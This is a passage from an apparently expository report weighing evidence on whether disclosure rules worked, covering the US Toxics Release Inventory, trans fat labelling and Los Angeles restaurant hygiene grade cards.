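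In a later draft under the same title, Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) used records of individual sales instead of district medians. Prices dropped soon after publication, but only within a few miles of the plants and mainly near the heaviest polluters. The effect was therefore much more local than readers might infer from a figure for a whole ZIP code.

The two sets of results are compatible. Bui and Mayer studied ordinary factories in one state, at a time when the data were new and hard to obtain. Sanders studied some of the largest polluters in the country in 2000, when EPA gave reporters lists of the worst plants in each new industry and anyone could look up a facility online. People seem to notice when a very large plant reports a very large figure, and to ignore smaller figures.

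But a fall in house prices puts little direct pressure on a factory. If 5,000 homes worth $150,000 each lose 2 per cent, their owners lose $15 million and the plant pays none of it. The plant may even gain, as Bui and Mayer point out, because land for an extension becomes cheaper. Owners can lobby or sue, but organising takes time, and each owner can benefit from a neighbour's campaign without helping. Sanders's result is therefore good evidence that users noticed the information, which is only the first half of the action cycle.

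Evidence that neighbours forced firms to act is mixed. Some activists bought newspaper advertisements to shame the worst polluters, and others negotiated agreements with individual plants. In a 1999 study that Harrison and Antweiler describe, Hamilton found that releases fell more between 1988 and 1991 where voter turnout was high, which suggests that politically active communities had some influence. Property values, education and race made no significant difference in that study, but other researchers found smaller improvements in poorer or less white areas, so disclosure may have disproportionately benefited people who were already well placed to complain.

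### The role of ordinary regulation

American factories also had to obey many environmental rules unrelated to disclosure. These rules tightened in some places but not others during the same years, and they could have reduced toxic releases even without the Inventory.

Bui examined this possibility in petroleum refineries. Refineries suit such a study because there are few of them, their technology is stable and well understood, and they cannot easily replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones. She matched each refinery's reports to confidential census data on its inputs, output and spending on pollution control.

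The refineries had become much cleaner since 1987, and this was not because they had switched to unlisted inputs or changed what they produced. But their toxic air releases closely tracked their emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and smog-forming compounds, which the government had regulated for years. Toxic releases were lower where refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, and varied with how strictly the local area regulated them.

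Some toxic chemicals listed in the Inventory, such as benzene, are also volatile compounds that help form smog. A refinery that seals its tanks to comply with a smog rule will therefore report less benzene to the Inventory, even if its managers never considered the Inventory.

Bui concludes that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause, and that people have overstated how effective disclosure was. However, refineries are a hard case for disclosure because their ordinary air pollutants are unusually heavily regulated. That regulation probably reduces toxic releases as a side effect more at refineries than at furniture factories or printing works.

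She also found that refineries released less toxic material per unit of output in states that had their own stricter rules on toxic chemicals, such as state-wide reduction targets. She therefore suggested that the Inventory worked mainly through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate. By 2004 about 35 states had passed laws extending the federal right to know. If she is right, regulation and disclosure were partly the same cause, because a state can hardly set a reduction target without data on releases.

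Canada introduced its own register, the National Pollutant Release Inventory, in 1993, and reported releases fell by 36 per cent in the first three years. Harrison and Antweiler tested whether pressure from communities or from regulators better explained changes at individual plants. They attribute most of the reductions to traditional regulation and call the evidence for voluntary cuts "rather weak". They could not tell whether the rest came from the threat of regulation or from public and market pressure.

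They also found signs that Canadian plants were shifting from less toxic to more toxic substances, and moving waste from one part of the environment to another. A total in pounds doesn't show such changes. If a plant stops releasing 100,000 pounds of acetone and starts releasing 1,000 pounds of something a thousand times as harmful per pound, its total falls by 99 per cent while the harm rises tenfold. A newspaper that ranked plants by total pounds would list it as cleaner than before.

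A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether the Inventory made American factories pollute less, because nobody tracked toxic releases systematically before 1987. Releases may already have been falling steadily, in which case the Inventory merely recorded the decline. The 43 per cent figure could also understate the effect of disclosure, because managers knew from 1986 that their figures would become public, and some may have made their easiest cuts before the 1988 baseline.

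### Reductions on paper

A plant can report a lower figure without releasing any less. Environmental groups call such drops phantom reductions, and the Inventory's rules make them possible in several ways.

Reporting thresholds can distort the national total. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 2,000. The following year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 1,900. Because it is now below the 25,000-pound threshold, it no longer has to file a form for that chemical. The reported national total falls by 2,000 pounds, although the plant has cut its releases by only 100. Sanders notes that firms appear in and vanish from the data for this reason, as well as when plants open or close. Plants can also cross the threshold in the other direction, so the bias depends on whether more are leaving the register than joining it, and a manager who wants to avoid publicity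 has a reason to leave.

Reported releases can also fall because a plant changes how it estimates them. A plant that replaces an outdated formula with measurements may find that its true releases are lower than it had reported. Harrison and Antweiler report that, in a 1991 study for EPA, changes in estimation methods were among the three most common reasons for a reported reduction, along with lower production and cuts at the source. Lower production does reduce pollution, but the pollution may return when business picks up.

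Firms can also relabel their waste. Natan and Miller found in 1998 that more than half of the reported reduction in production-related waste existed only on paper. Some firms had moved a waste stream into a category that they did not have to report. This is the most damaging figure in the literature, but it does not mean that half of the 43 per cent reduction was illusory. Production-related waste includes everything a plant recycles, burns for energy or treats, which together made up 90 per cent of the total in 2023. Releases to the environment are a much smaller quantity, and firms have fewer ways to redefine them.

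De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared reported emissions with readings from independent air monitors near the plants. According to Sanders, the declines that firms reported often differed from those the monitors measured. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the reports against Benford's law, which holds that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and each higher first digit is less common. Some of the reported emissions did not follow this pattern, and some appeared to come from rules of thumb. A plant that rounds its estimate to 5,000 pounds every year is not necessarily lying, but readers can learn little from its figure about small changes in what it releases.

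These problems are serious for anyone comparing one plant with another or one year with the next. It is less clear that they undermine the broad trend. Harrison and Antweiler observe that a firm wanting to look clean has a reason to understate its releases from the first year onwards, and that a constant understatement would not create a decline.

### PFAS as a new test

Whenever EPA adds a chemical to the list, researchers have another chance to see whether disclosure changes what plants do. The most important recent additions are PFAS, which manufacturers use to make products resist heat, water and grease. They break down so slowly that they accumulate in the environment and in people. A 2020 law requires EPA to add new PFAS automatically each year once they meet certain criteria. The number of listed PFAS reached 206 in February 2026, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical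 Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026).

The early PFAS figures show how hard it is to learn anything from totals. For 2022, EPA reported that 50 facilities had managed 1.2 million pounds of PFAS as waste, 8 per cent less than the year before. For 2023, EPA (2025) reported 61 facilities and 1.6 million pounds, but also a 16 per cent fall in releases. Waste per facility rose from 24,000 pounds to about 26,000. The list also grew from 180 substances to 189 that year, so some of the additional waste may have existed before it had to be reported.

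None of these numbers shows that disclosure had an effect. Like the original 1987 data, they have no baseline from before reporting began, and manufacturers have had other reasons to abandon PFAS, including lawsuits and drinking water limits. The reporting rules have also kept changing. Starting with the 2024 reporting year, EPA ended an exemption for small concentrations, which could raise the reported amounts even if plants used less.

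A convincing test would need measurements from before and after a substance joined the list that do not depend on the Inventory, such as concentrations in rivers downstream of the plants. It could then compare listed PFAS with similar unlisted ones from the same kinds of plant. If only the listed substances declined, disclosure would be a likely cause, unless plants had replaced them with the unlisted ones. The latest addition, PFHxS-Na, might suit such a study, but the first reports on it are not due until July 2027.

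### How much credit disclosure deserves

Disclosure cannot explain the whole 43 per cent fall, because some of it came from changes in estimation and reporting, and some from rules on other pollutants. The studies that compare disclosure with regulation most directly, Bui's on refineries and Harrison and Antweiler's on Canada, both found that regulation had the larger effect. The research does not give an exact share, but if other American industries were similar, disclosure alone probably caused less than half of the real reduction, and perhaps much less.

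The Toxics Release Inventory probably had some effect. Firms whose shares fell furthest made larger cuts than their rivals, and private plants near their headquarters improved faster than others subject to the same disclosure requirement. Each result has other possible explanations, but managers who saw their plants in a newspaper's list of the worst polluters are unlikely to have all ignored it. Consumers played almost no visible part. Any improvement the Inventory achieved came from changes inside factories, probably prompted by managers, investors, journalists and officials.

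How much credit the Inventory deserves also depends on what states would have done without it. If a state would have set the same limits on toxic releases anyway, regulation alone caused those cuts. If officials acted only because they learned from the Inventory which plants released the most, it helped cause cuts that researchers would attribute to regulation. Bui's evidence on state rules suggests the second possibility, which would raise disclosure's share of the credit, but only in places where a government was willing to use the data.

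## Why did food makers remove trans fat once it had to be labelled?

Researchers studying the Toxics Release Inventory rely mostly on figures that factories compile themselves. Trans fat is easier to study because anyone can read the ingredient list on a packet, and laboratories can measure the trans fat in people's blood.

### A cheap fat that keeps well

Most trans fat in American food came from partially hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers make by reacting vegetable oil with hydrogen. The molecules in ordinary vegetable oil are bent, so they pack loosely and the oil stays liquid at room temperature. Hydrogenation straightens many of them, partly by turning them into trans fat, so the oil becomes semi-solid. Meat and dairy also naturally contain small amounts of trans fat.

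Manufacturers used partially hydrogenated oil, which contains trans fat, in margarine, cookies, pastry and fried snacks. *New Food Choices Free of Trans Fats Better Align U.S. Diets* (Rahkovsky, Martinez and Kuchler, 2012), a study for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), explains that the oil cost less than the alternatives and gave products a longer shelf life. Its use grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people thought it healthier than animal fat. A manufacturer that gave it up risked higher ingredient costs and a worse-tasting product, with no reward as long as shoppers didn't mind trans fat.

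Evidence of harm came from two kinds of research. In feeding trials, researchers gave volunteers trans fat for a few weeks and measured their cholesterol. In cohort studies, they followed large groups of people for years and recorded who developed heart disease.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used pooled results from five feeding trials. Suppose someone gets 1 per cent of their energy from trans fat instead of monounsaturated fat, the main fat in olive oil. Their LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries, rises by 1.5 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and their HDL cholesterol, which seems to protect them, falls by 0.4 mg/dL. FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003), the rule that put trans fat on the label, converts these changes into an increase in the risk of coronary heart disease:

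From LDL: 1.5 × 0.7% × 1.4 = 1.47%

From HDL: 0.4 × 2.5% × 1.4 = 1.40%

The middle number in each line is the change in risk for each mg/dL of cholesterol. The 1.4 corrects for measurement error. A single blood test measures someone's usual cholesterol imprecisely, which makes its link with heart disease look weaker than it is. Together the two effects raise the risk by about 2.9 per cent for every 1 per cent of energy from trans fat. In the mid-1990s American adults got about 2.6 per cent of their energy from trans fat, or nearly 6 g a day.

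The cohort studies found higher risks than this formula predicts. Trans fat may do harm in ways other than through its effect on cholesterol, or people who ate a lot of it may have had other unhealthy habits. FDA therefore left the cohort results out of its calculations and put most weight on LDL, for which the evidence was strongest.

### From petition to label

In February 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, petitioned FDA to count trans fat on the nutrition label. The label already listed saturated fat, which, like trans fat, raises LDL cholesterol. CSPI argued that leaving out trans fat made many foods look better for the heart than they were. FDA had considered including trans fat a year earlier but decided that scientists disagreed too much about it.

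FDA proposed a rule in November 1999 and received more than 1,650 letters about it. In September 2001 the White House budget office, which normally reviews rules after agencies have drafted them, publicly urged FDA to give this one priority. The Institute of Medicine then advised people to eat as little trans fat as they could while keeping a nutritious diet. FDA published the final rule on 11 July 2003. Labelling became mandatory on 1 January 2006, almost twelve years after the petition, though some manufacturers got extensions until 2008.

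The 1999 proposal would have added trans fat to the figure for saturated fat and explained the total in a footnote. Some commenters told FDA that reformulating baked goods would not pay unless trans fat had its own line or was otherwise more prominent. The final rule gave it its own line, directly below saturated fat. FDA also dropped a planned note telling people to keep their intake as low as possible, and it set no recommended daily limit. Shoppers could therefore see how many grams a product contained but not how many were too many, although a zero was easy enough to understand.

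### A forecast that was far too low

To compare the rule's benefits with its costs, FDA had to predict how the label would change diets. It started from the 1.964 per cent of energy that adults got from hydrogenated products.

| Source of the change | Trans fat before the rule (% of energy) | Expected fall (% of energy) |
|---|---|---|
| Margarine makers reformulate | 0.359 | 0.0359 |
| Makers of other foods reformulate | 1.605 | None counted |
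| Shoppers choose differently | All of the remainder | 0.0019 |
| Total | 1.964 | 0.0378 |

FDA expected a total fall of about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent of it coming from changes in recipes and 5 per cent from changes in shopping. It therefore expected from the start that producers would respond.

FDA chose low numbers to avoid overstating the benefits. Its evidence suggested that shoppers might cut their intake by 0.5 to 5.5 per cent, but it used 0.1 per cent. It assumed that margarine makers would remove a tenth of their trans fat, although it knew that manufacturers in several European countries had removed all of it. Even with these assumptions, it expected the label to prevent 240 to 480 deaths a year after three years.

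Other foods supplied 82 per cent of the trans fat from hydrogenated products, and FDA counted no reduction in any of them. It expected some crackers, cookies, cakes and doughnuts to change eventually, but left them out of its estimate because commenters disagreed about whether bakers could find a suitable fat at a reasonable price.

The 1999 proposal had projected more reformulation, with scenarios that included some baked goods and all the remaining margarine. These implied a fall of 14 to 20 per cent in trans fat from hydrogenated oils. Manufacturers and others objected that this was unrealistic. FDA later put the cost of reformulation at $440,000 per product, excluding any increase in ingredient prices, and expected only 30 margarines to change.

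### What happened to the recipes

The market-research company Mintel records new foods as they reach American shops. Between 2001 and 2009, the share of new chips and similar snacks that contained partially hydrogenated oil fell by 45 percentage points. Among new cookies it fell by 42 points, even though bakers need a solid fat and had been expected to struggle. By 2009 only 1 per cent of the new chips and 9 per cent of the new cookies declared any trans fat on the label.

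Rahkovsky and colleagues used the same database to study a wider range of foods and found that the trans fat content of new products fell markedly between 2005 and 2010. But new products can improve while older ones, which people may buy much more often, stay the same. Researchers had to follow individual foods to find out whether manufacturers had changed what they were already selling.

In a 2010 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Mozaffarian and colleagues examined 83 foods whose makers had cut the trans fat, 58 from supermarkets and 25 from restaurants. The average reduction was 92 per cent. Because the foods were chosen for having been reformulated, the results show how much trans fat makers removed when they reformulated, but not how many makers did so.

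*Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) tracked 360 products that contained at least 0.5 g of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011 manufacturers had discontinued 90 of them. Of the other 270, two-thirds contained less trans fat than before, and the average had fallen from 1.9 g to 0.9 g per serving. Staff at CSPI, which had petitioned for the label, gathered the original list, but the figures came from printed labels that anyone could check.

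The averages conceal large differences between foods:

| Food | Trans fat per serving, 2007 | Trans fat per serving, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| French fries and other potatoes | 1.3 g | 0.1 g |
| Doughnuts | 3.1 g | 0.3 g |
| Crackers | 2.3 g | 0.4 g |
| Cookies, biscuits and bars | 1.9 g | 1.1 g |
| Pies | 3.2 g | 1.7 g |
| Margarines | 2.0 g | 1.6 g |
| Popcorn | 4.5 g | 3.8 g |

Technical difficulty explains only part of this. The trans fat in Safeway's popcorn fell from 4.5 g to zero, while General Mills's rose from 5 g to 6 g. Otite and colleagues found that at least one product in each of the slowest categories had dropped below 0.5 g, so its rivals could probably have done the same.

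Progress also slowed. Average trans fat fell by 30.3 per cent between 2007 and 2008, by 12.1 per cent over the next two years, and by 3.4 per cent between 2010 and 2011. The slowdown is difficult to interpret because of how the sample was chosen. By 2007 the label had been compulsory for a year, and the sample left out manufacturers that had already reformulated. The study therefore followed the slower manufacturers, and by 2010 only the slowest of those. It probably understates how much the whole market had changed, but it gives a good picture of the firms that did not reformulate in response to labelling.

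Neither study weighted its products by sales, so neither measures average exposure.

### Did saturated fat take its place?

Some cookie makers replaced trans fat with palm oil or butter, which are also unhealthy. Between 2001 and 2009, the share of new cookies containing palm oil rose by 41 percentage points, and the saturated fat in new cookies rose by about half a gram per 30 g serving. Chip makers switched mainly to sunflower, canola and other oils low in saturated fat, and their products showed no lasting increase in saturated fat.

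Cookies seem to have been an exception. The combined total of saturated and trans fat fell in most of the 83 foods from the 2010 letter, according to Baking Business' *Trans fat reductions exceed saturated fat gains*. HealthDay's *Healthier Fats Replacing Trans Fats, Study Finds* reports Mozaffarian's view that saturated fat had replaced trans fat in only a minority of the products, including some bakery items. He thought a company already paying to develop a new recipe had good reason to make it healthier in other ways too.

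Rahkovsky and colleagues found that new products without trans fat generally contained less saturated fat, salt and calories than new products with it. This is weaker evidence about substitution because it compares different foods. A firm that launches a cereal bar without trans fat may never have considered making it with hydrogenated oil.

The label itself made it less attractive to replace trans fat with saturated fat. Saturated fat already had its own line, so a manufacturer that switched to palm oil would lower the trans fat figure but raise the saturated fat figure above it. Some commenters had complained to FDA that such a swap would bring no competitive advantage. Plants reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory faced no such check on substitutes.

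Even replacing all the trans fat with the same amount of saturated fat would have done some good. By FDA's figures, this leaves LDL cholesterol almost unchanged but raises HDL. If HDL protects the heart as FDA's formula assumes, the risk of heart disease falls by 1.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of energy switched from trans fat to saturated fat, compared with 2.9 per cent if monounsaturated fat replaces it.

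### When 0 g does not mean zero

The FDA allows a manufacturer to print 0 g on the label if a serving contains less than 0.5 g of trans fat, because laboratories could not reliably measure smaller amounts. If a cookie contains 1.5 g of trans fat per 100 g, a 40 g serving contains 0.6 g, which the manufacturer has to declare. A 30 g serving of the same cookie contains 0.45 g, so the manufacturer can print 0 g.

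Someone who eats four servings like this in a day, perhaps of cookies, crackers, cake and a frozen pie, takes in 1.8 g of trans fat from foods all labelled 0 g. That is about 16 calories, or 0.8 per cent of a 2,000-calorie diet, which by FDA's formula raises the risk of heart disease by about 2.3 per cent. It is nearly a third of what the average adult was eating in the mid-1990s. Shoppers could avoid this trans fat only by looking for "partially hydrogenated" in the ingredients.

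Many foods fell into this gap. Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, checked 4,340 top-selling products and found partially hydrogenated oil in 391 of them, or 9 per cent. Of these, 84 per cent listed 0 g of trans fat on the label.

The rounding rule gave manufacturers a strong reason to get below 0.5 g and very little reason to go further. Of the 178 products whose trans fat fell in the study by Otite and colleagues, 146 ended below the threshold, and half of those still contained hydrogenated oil. Products that stayed above the threshold averaged 1.9 g at both the beginning and the end, so manufacturers who could not reach a printed zero mostly did not make smaller cuts.

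This is some of the best evidence that the label itself influenced recipes. The manufacturers behaved much as we would expect if they cared about the printed number. If they had worried only about their customers' heart health, they would have had no reason to stop just under 0.5 g, and many would have made partial cuts on the way down.

The loophole left less trans fat in food than it might appear to. The 73 products that listed zero trans fat but still contained some hydrogenated oil had lost an average of 1.4 g of trans fat per serving. Otite and colleagues tested three such products in a laboratory and found an average of 0.3 g left. A stricter rule would have required manufacturers to disclose that remainder, but it might also have discouraged those who could reach 0.4 g cheaply but could not reach zero.

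### Who checks the numbers

Manufacturers calculate the figures on their own labels, and the government rarely checks them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this enforcement record as a warning to people who want similar labels for AI training data. Citing work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, it reports that FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. When FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. FDA and USDA, which regulates meat and poultry, both later stopped random sampling.

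Private lawsuits fill only some of the gap. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a false food label, but it does let competitors sue. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a drink that it said misled people about its pomegranate content. Consumer groups can sue under state laws, but Shen and colleagues think these suits are expensive and have done little to make labels more reliable overall.

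None of these figures concerns trans fat. Manufacturers probably find vitamins harder to state accurately than fat, because vitamins break down in storage. Rivals and campaigners can also easily check the ingredient list, since a product with hydrogenated oil near the top is unlikely to be almost free of trans fat. Still, with so little official testing, a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether trans fat fell less than the labels showed, just as emissions at some factories fell less than the factories reported.

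### What blood tests show

Blood tests can show whether people's trans fat levels fell without relying on manufacturers' labels. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat levels in white American adults were 58 per cent lower in blood samples from 2009 than in those from 2000, according to Food Safety News' *Dramatic Drop in U.S. Trans Fat Levels*.

Later studies covered the rest of the population. *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell* (Restrepo, 2017) reports that these levels fell by 52.5 per cent among adults of all ethnic groups between 1999–2000 and 2009–2010, after adjusting for changes in the population and in people's habits. *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010* (Restrepo, 2020), which used the same national survey, reports a fall of 61.9 per cent among children and adolescents.

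These declines are more than twenty times the 2 per cent that FDA had forecast, though the figures are not directly comparable. FDA was predicting only the label's effect by January 2006, while the blood tests reflect everything that happened over a decade. But even the most optimistic scenario in the 1999 proposal predicted a much smaller decline than the blood tests showed.

The type of trans fat most common in hydrogenated oils fell by 58.6 per cent in adults, but a type that occurs naturally in dairy products also fell, by 51.3 per cent, even though producers had not reformulated milk. Hydrogenated oils contain some of this second type too, which may be enough to explain its fall. People may also have been eating less dairy fat. If so, changes in diet contributed more to the overall decline than the reformulation studies suggest.

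The blood studies do not show whether people bought different food or the same food with a new recipe. There is little evidence on what shoppers did. Rahkovsky and colleagues called a new product a success if at least 1 per cent of the shops in their sample stocked it. Products without trans fat succeeded about as often as products with it. Among the products without it, those with a "no trans fats" claim on the front of the packet did better than those that showed this only in the nutrition panel.

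Shoppers may therefore have noticed the large print on the front of the package but ignored the small print on the back. But companies probably put the claim on products they were already promoting heavily. Most products that qualified for the claim didn't carry it, perhaps because makers of treats feared it would make their products sound less tasty. If manufacturers had expected trans fat to decide many purchases, they would presumably have advertised its absence more often.

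Rahkovsky and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by Kozup, Burton and Creyer, who concluded that listing trans fat on labels might not change shoppers' behaviour much unless a publicity campaign explained the figure. Recipes changed widely, and there is little sign that shoppers used the new line on the label, so producers probably caused most of the fall in blood levels of trans fat.

### What else was pushing manufacturers

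Manufacturers began changing their recipes well before they had to label trans fat. The share of new chips made with hydrogenated oil dropped sharply in 2003, when FDA published the final rule, and again in 2006 and 2008. The share for new cookies fell later, with large drops in 2006 and 2009. FDA noted in the rule that at least one company had already announced it would cut the trans fat in its snacks. These firms may have been anticipating the label or responding to other worries.

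Companies also faced lawsuits over trans fat. In May 2003 a Californian lawyer sued Kraft to stop it selling Oreos to children while the cookies contained trans fat. He dropped the case within weeks, but by then it had made national news. CSPI sued restaurant chains that fried food in hydrogenated oil. The Kraft case came two months before the final labelling rule, so we cannot tell from the timing of the 2003 changes how much each contributed to them.

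American newspapers and wire services also carried about 14,500 reports mentioning trans fat between 1999 and 2009. Coverage began to climb in 2002 and peaked in 2007, a year after the label became compulsory. It followed the debates over city and state bans more closely than it followed FDA's timetable.

Manufacturers also needed a substitute. Seed companies and oil processors developed soybean and sunflower oils that could withstand frying without hydrogenation, but frying was the smaller part of the problem. *Predicted Changes in Fatty Acid Intakes, Plasma Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, a modelling study, estimated that Americans got 1.4 per cent of their energy from trans fat in hydrogenated soybean oil. Using the new liquid oils wherever they would work would reduce this only to 1.1 per cent. Using palm-based fats in foods that need a solid fat would reduce it to 0.5 per cent,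 and doing both would reduce it to 0.2 per cent.

The new oils were partly a result of the label. A seed company has more reason to invest in a frying oil when hundreds of food companies are about to need one. FDA had predicted that higher demand would encourage producers to expand and that prices would then fall. A study that treated the supply of oils as a separate cause would therefore underestimate the label's effect.

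City and state bans came too late to explain the early changes. New York's ban on trans fat in restaurants took effect in 2007, and Philadelphia, Baltimore and California also passed bans. These covered restaurant food, though a baker or oil company that supplied both restaurants and supermarkets might have changed all its products at once. Restaurants did not have to print the federal nutrition label, yet the restaurant foods in Mozaffarian's 2010 letter lost more trans fat per serving than the supermarket foods (3.2 g against 1.8 g). Bans, lawsuits and better oils are more likely explanations for the restaurant reductions than the label.

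Trans fat also declined in Britain, where no law required it to be labelled. *Changes in plasma phospholipid fatty acid profiles over 13 years* reports that in a group of people from Norfolk, England, trans fat fell from 0.39 to 0.14 per cent of the fats measured in their blood between the mid-1990s and 2004–2011. That 64 per cent fall was slightly larger than the fall among American adults.

The comparison is rough because the Norfolk study followed one ageing group in one county, started several years earlier, and measured a different part of the blood. Multinational food companies may also have carried recipes from one market to the other. But the comparison is the closest available to a placebo test, and it shows that trans fat could fall by more than half without a compulsory label.

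Michael Jacobson, who led CSPI and helped write the reformulation studies, told reporters in 2012 that credit "is shared by many parties". Without the label, it is hard to explain why recipes clustered just below 0.5 g or why so many changed in 2006. The label is less necessary to explain the level of trans fat in 2009, because publicity and better oils were pushing American manufacturers to cut it, as they were British ones. The label probably made the change faster and more widespread, but nobody has shown how much smaller the fall would have been without it.

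### What was left for a ban to do

In 2003, Denmark directly limited how much trans fat manufacturers could put in food, and by 2005 the fat had virtually disappeared from Danish products. But most of the decline in how much Danes ate came before the limit. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, a review of many countries' policies, reports that average intake fell from 4.5 g a day in 1976 to 1.5 g in 1995.

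Voluntary schemes have usually achieved less than Denmark's limit. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* reports that reformulation by Dutch manufacturers lowered intake from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent of energy. It also reports that intake in Canada fell from 4.9 g a day in 2004 to 3.4 g in 2008 after the government set voluntary limits. However, Canada had also made trans fat labelling compulsory at the end of 2005, so the fall cannot be attributed to the voluntary limits alone.

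*A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic* notes that deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease fell substantially after the Danish limit and the New York ban. Part of that decline would have happened anyway, because smoking was falling and treatment was improving. A health benefit is still very plausible, since both rules removed a fat that raises the risk of heart disease.

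In the United States, labelling had left several groups of foods largely unchanged. Restaurants were exempt unless they made a nutrition claim, and small firms' products with low sales were also exempt. USDA had not adopted the labelling rule for the foods it regulates, such as pot pies, according to Food Safety News. Some large companies listed the trans fat on the label without changing the recipe, which the law allowed. In 2012, Clapp and colleagues found 61 top-selling products that declared trans fat, with an average of 1.7 g per serving and as much as 4.5 g.

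By then recipes were barely improving. In 2011, 124 of the 270 products that Otite and colleagues followed still contained at least 0.5 g of trans fat, and only 31 had had their trans fat reduced in the previous year. Shoppers who cared about trans fat had presumably already switched brands, so the remaining manufacturers risked losing few customers if they kept using it. Otite and colleagues concluded that FDA could solve the problem quickly by withdrawing the oils' "generally recognized as safe" status, which let companies use them without special approval.

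In 2013, FDA proposed ending most uses of partially hydrogenated oils. It made the decision final in June 2015 and gave manufacturers three years to comply. The new rule covered restaurants as well as packaged food, and it closed the loophole that had let companies use the oils in amounts that rounded to zero on the label. The World Health Organization now recommends that every country either ban the oils or limit trans fat to 2 g per 100 g of fat.

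The label made the ban easier to adopt because the companies that reformulated in response to it showed that the rest could too. In 2003 bakers could tell FDA that suitable fats were scarce, expensive or untested, and FDA was unsure enough to leave baked goods out of its forecast. By 2012 Clapp and colleagues could point to comparable products made without partially hydrogenated oils in every category they examined.

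## Did hygiene grades make restaurants cleaner and diners safer?

Food makers removed trans fat from their recipes even though there is little sign that shoppers used the label. Los Angeles diners paid more attention to the hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows. After the cards went up, restaurants with an A earned more, and average inspection scores rose. Later work has cast serious doubt on a belief that researchers and officials held for years, that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by a fifth.

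### How the grades worked

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens and broadcast the footage over three evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

Inspectors started from 100 points and subtracted a set number for each type of violation. They took off 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 5 for badly washed utensils, 3 for signs of cockroaches, and 2 for a dirty but working toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score instead of a letter. The county closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation.

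A restaurant with a dirty toilet, badly washed utensils and signs of cockroaches would lose 10 points but still get an A if the inspector found nothing else wrong.

County inspectors issued a card at every restaurant they visited after the rule took effect, but each of the county's 88 cities decided whether restaurants had to display it. By the end of 1998, about 80 per cent of restaurants were in places that required this, and the rest could choose whether to display the card.

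### What happened to scores and sales

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined data on every county inspection from 1996 to 1998, restaurants' quarterly revenue (from confidential sales tax returns), and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999. They could match inspections to complete tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but most of the increase came from changes in how inspectors scored. Until July 1997, inspectors could deduct up to 40 points based on their overall impression of a restaurant. Jin and Leslie estimate that dropping this deduction raised the average by 8.1 points, and that a revised list of violations in March 1998 added another 2.3. They estimate that the grade cards raised scores by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.3 where it was voluntary.

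Every restaurant inspected after January 1998 got a card, so there were no ungraded inspections to compare with the graded ones. The estimated effect on scores therefore depends mainly on comparing the county before and after the change.

The revenue estimates come from a better design. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group for those that already had one. A change in a restaurant's score had a measurable effect on its revenue only after the cards were introduced.

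| Grade | Change in revenue where display was compulsory |
|---|---|
| A | +5.7% |
| B | +0.7% |
| C | −1.0% |

The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so moving from a B to an A was worth roughly $13,000 in annual sales. Starting in the second half of 1998, an owner who had fixed the problems could request a new inspection for $161.

Where display was voluntary, A restaurants gained only 3.3 per cent, and those with a B or C did about as well. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners there misunderstood the rule. The press had reported that display was compulsory, so diners may have assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. Restaurants with poor grades could therefore hide them without losing much business, contrary to the unravelling argument. Display was also voluntary in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced grade cards in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*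 (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of later inspections there led to a grade being posted online.

The Los Angeles results fit the action cycle well, because diners reacted and owners had a financial reason to respond. But the shift in business between restaurants was too small to make eating out much safer by itself. Suppose A, B and C restaurants serve 50, 35 and 15 per cent of meals and cause 1, 2 and 4 cases of food poisoning per million meals, respectively, for an average of 1.8. If the number of meals at each changes in line with the revenue figures, the average falls by 1.4 per cent, to about 1.78. A large improvement in health would have to come mainly from cleaner kitchens.

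### The fall in hospital admissions

Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie therefore chose a measure that did not depend on inspectors, hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that people nearly always catch from food.

Food-related hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell 13.3 per cent, from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998, while in the rest of California they rose 3.2 per cent. Los Angeles admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, rose 2.9 per cent, so people were not simply going to hospital less often. Jin and Leslie then allowed for cities making display compulsory on different dates, and estimated that compulsory grade cards cut food-related admissions by 20 per cent and voluntary cards by 13 per cent.

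A 20 per cent fall in food poisoning admissions is surprisingly large. Many people catch food poisoning at home, and if restaurants caused half of the admissions, the number they caused would have had to fall by 40 per cent. The county also graded supermarkets, which may have made home cooking a little safer. Even so, such a large fall is a lot to expect from a rise of about 4 points in inspection scores.

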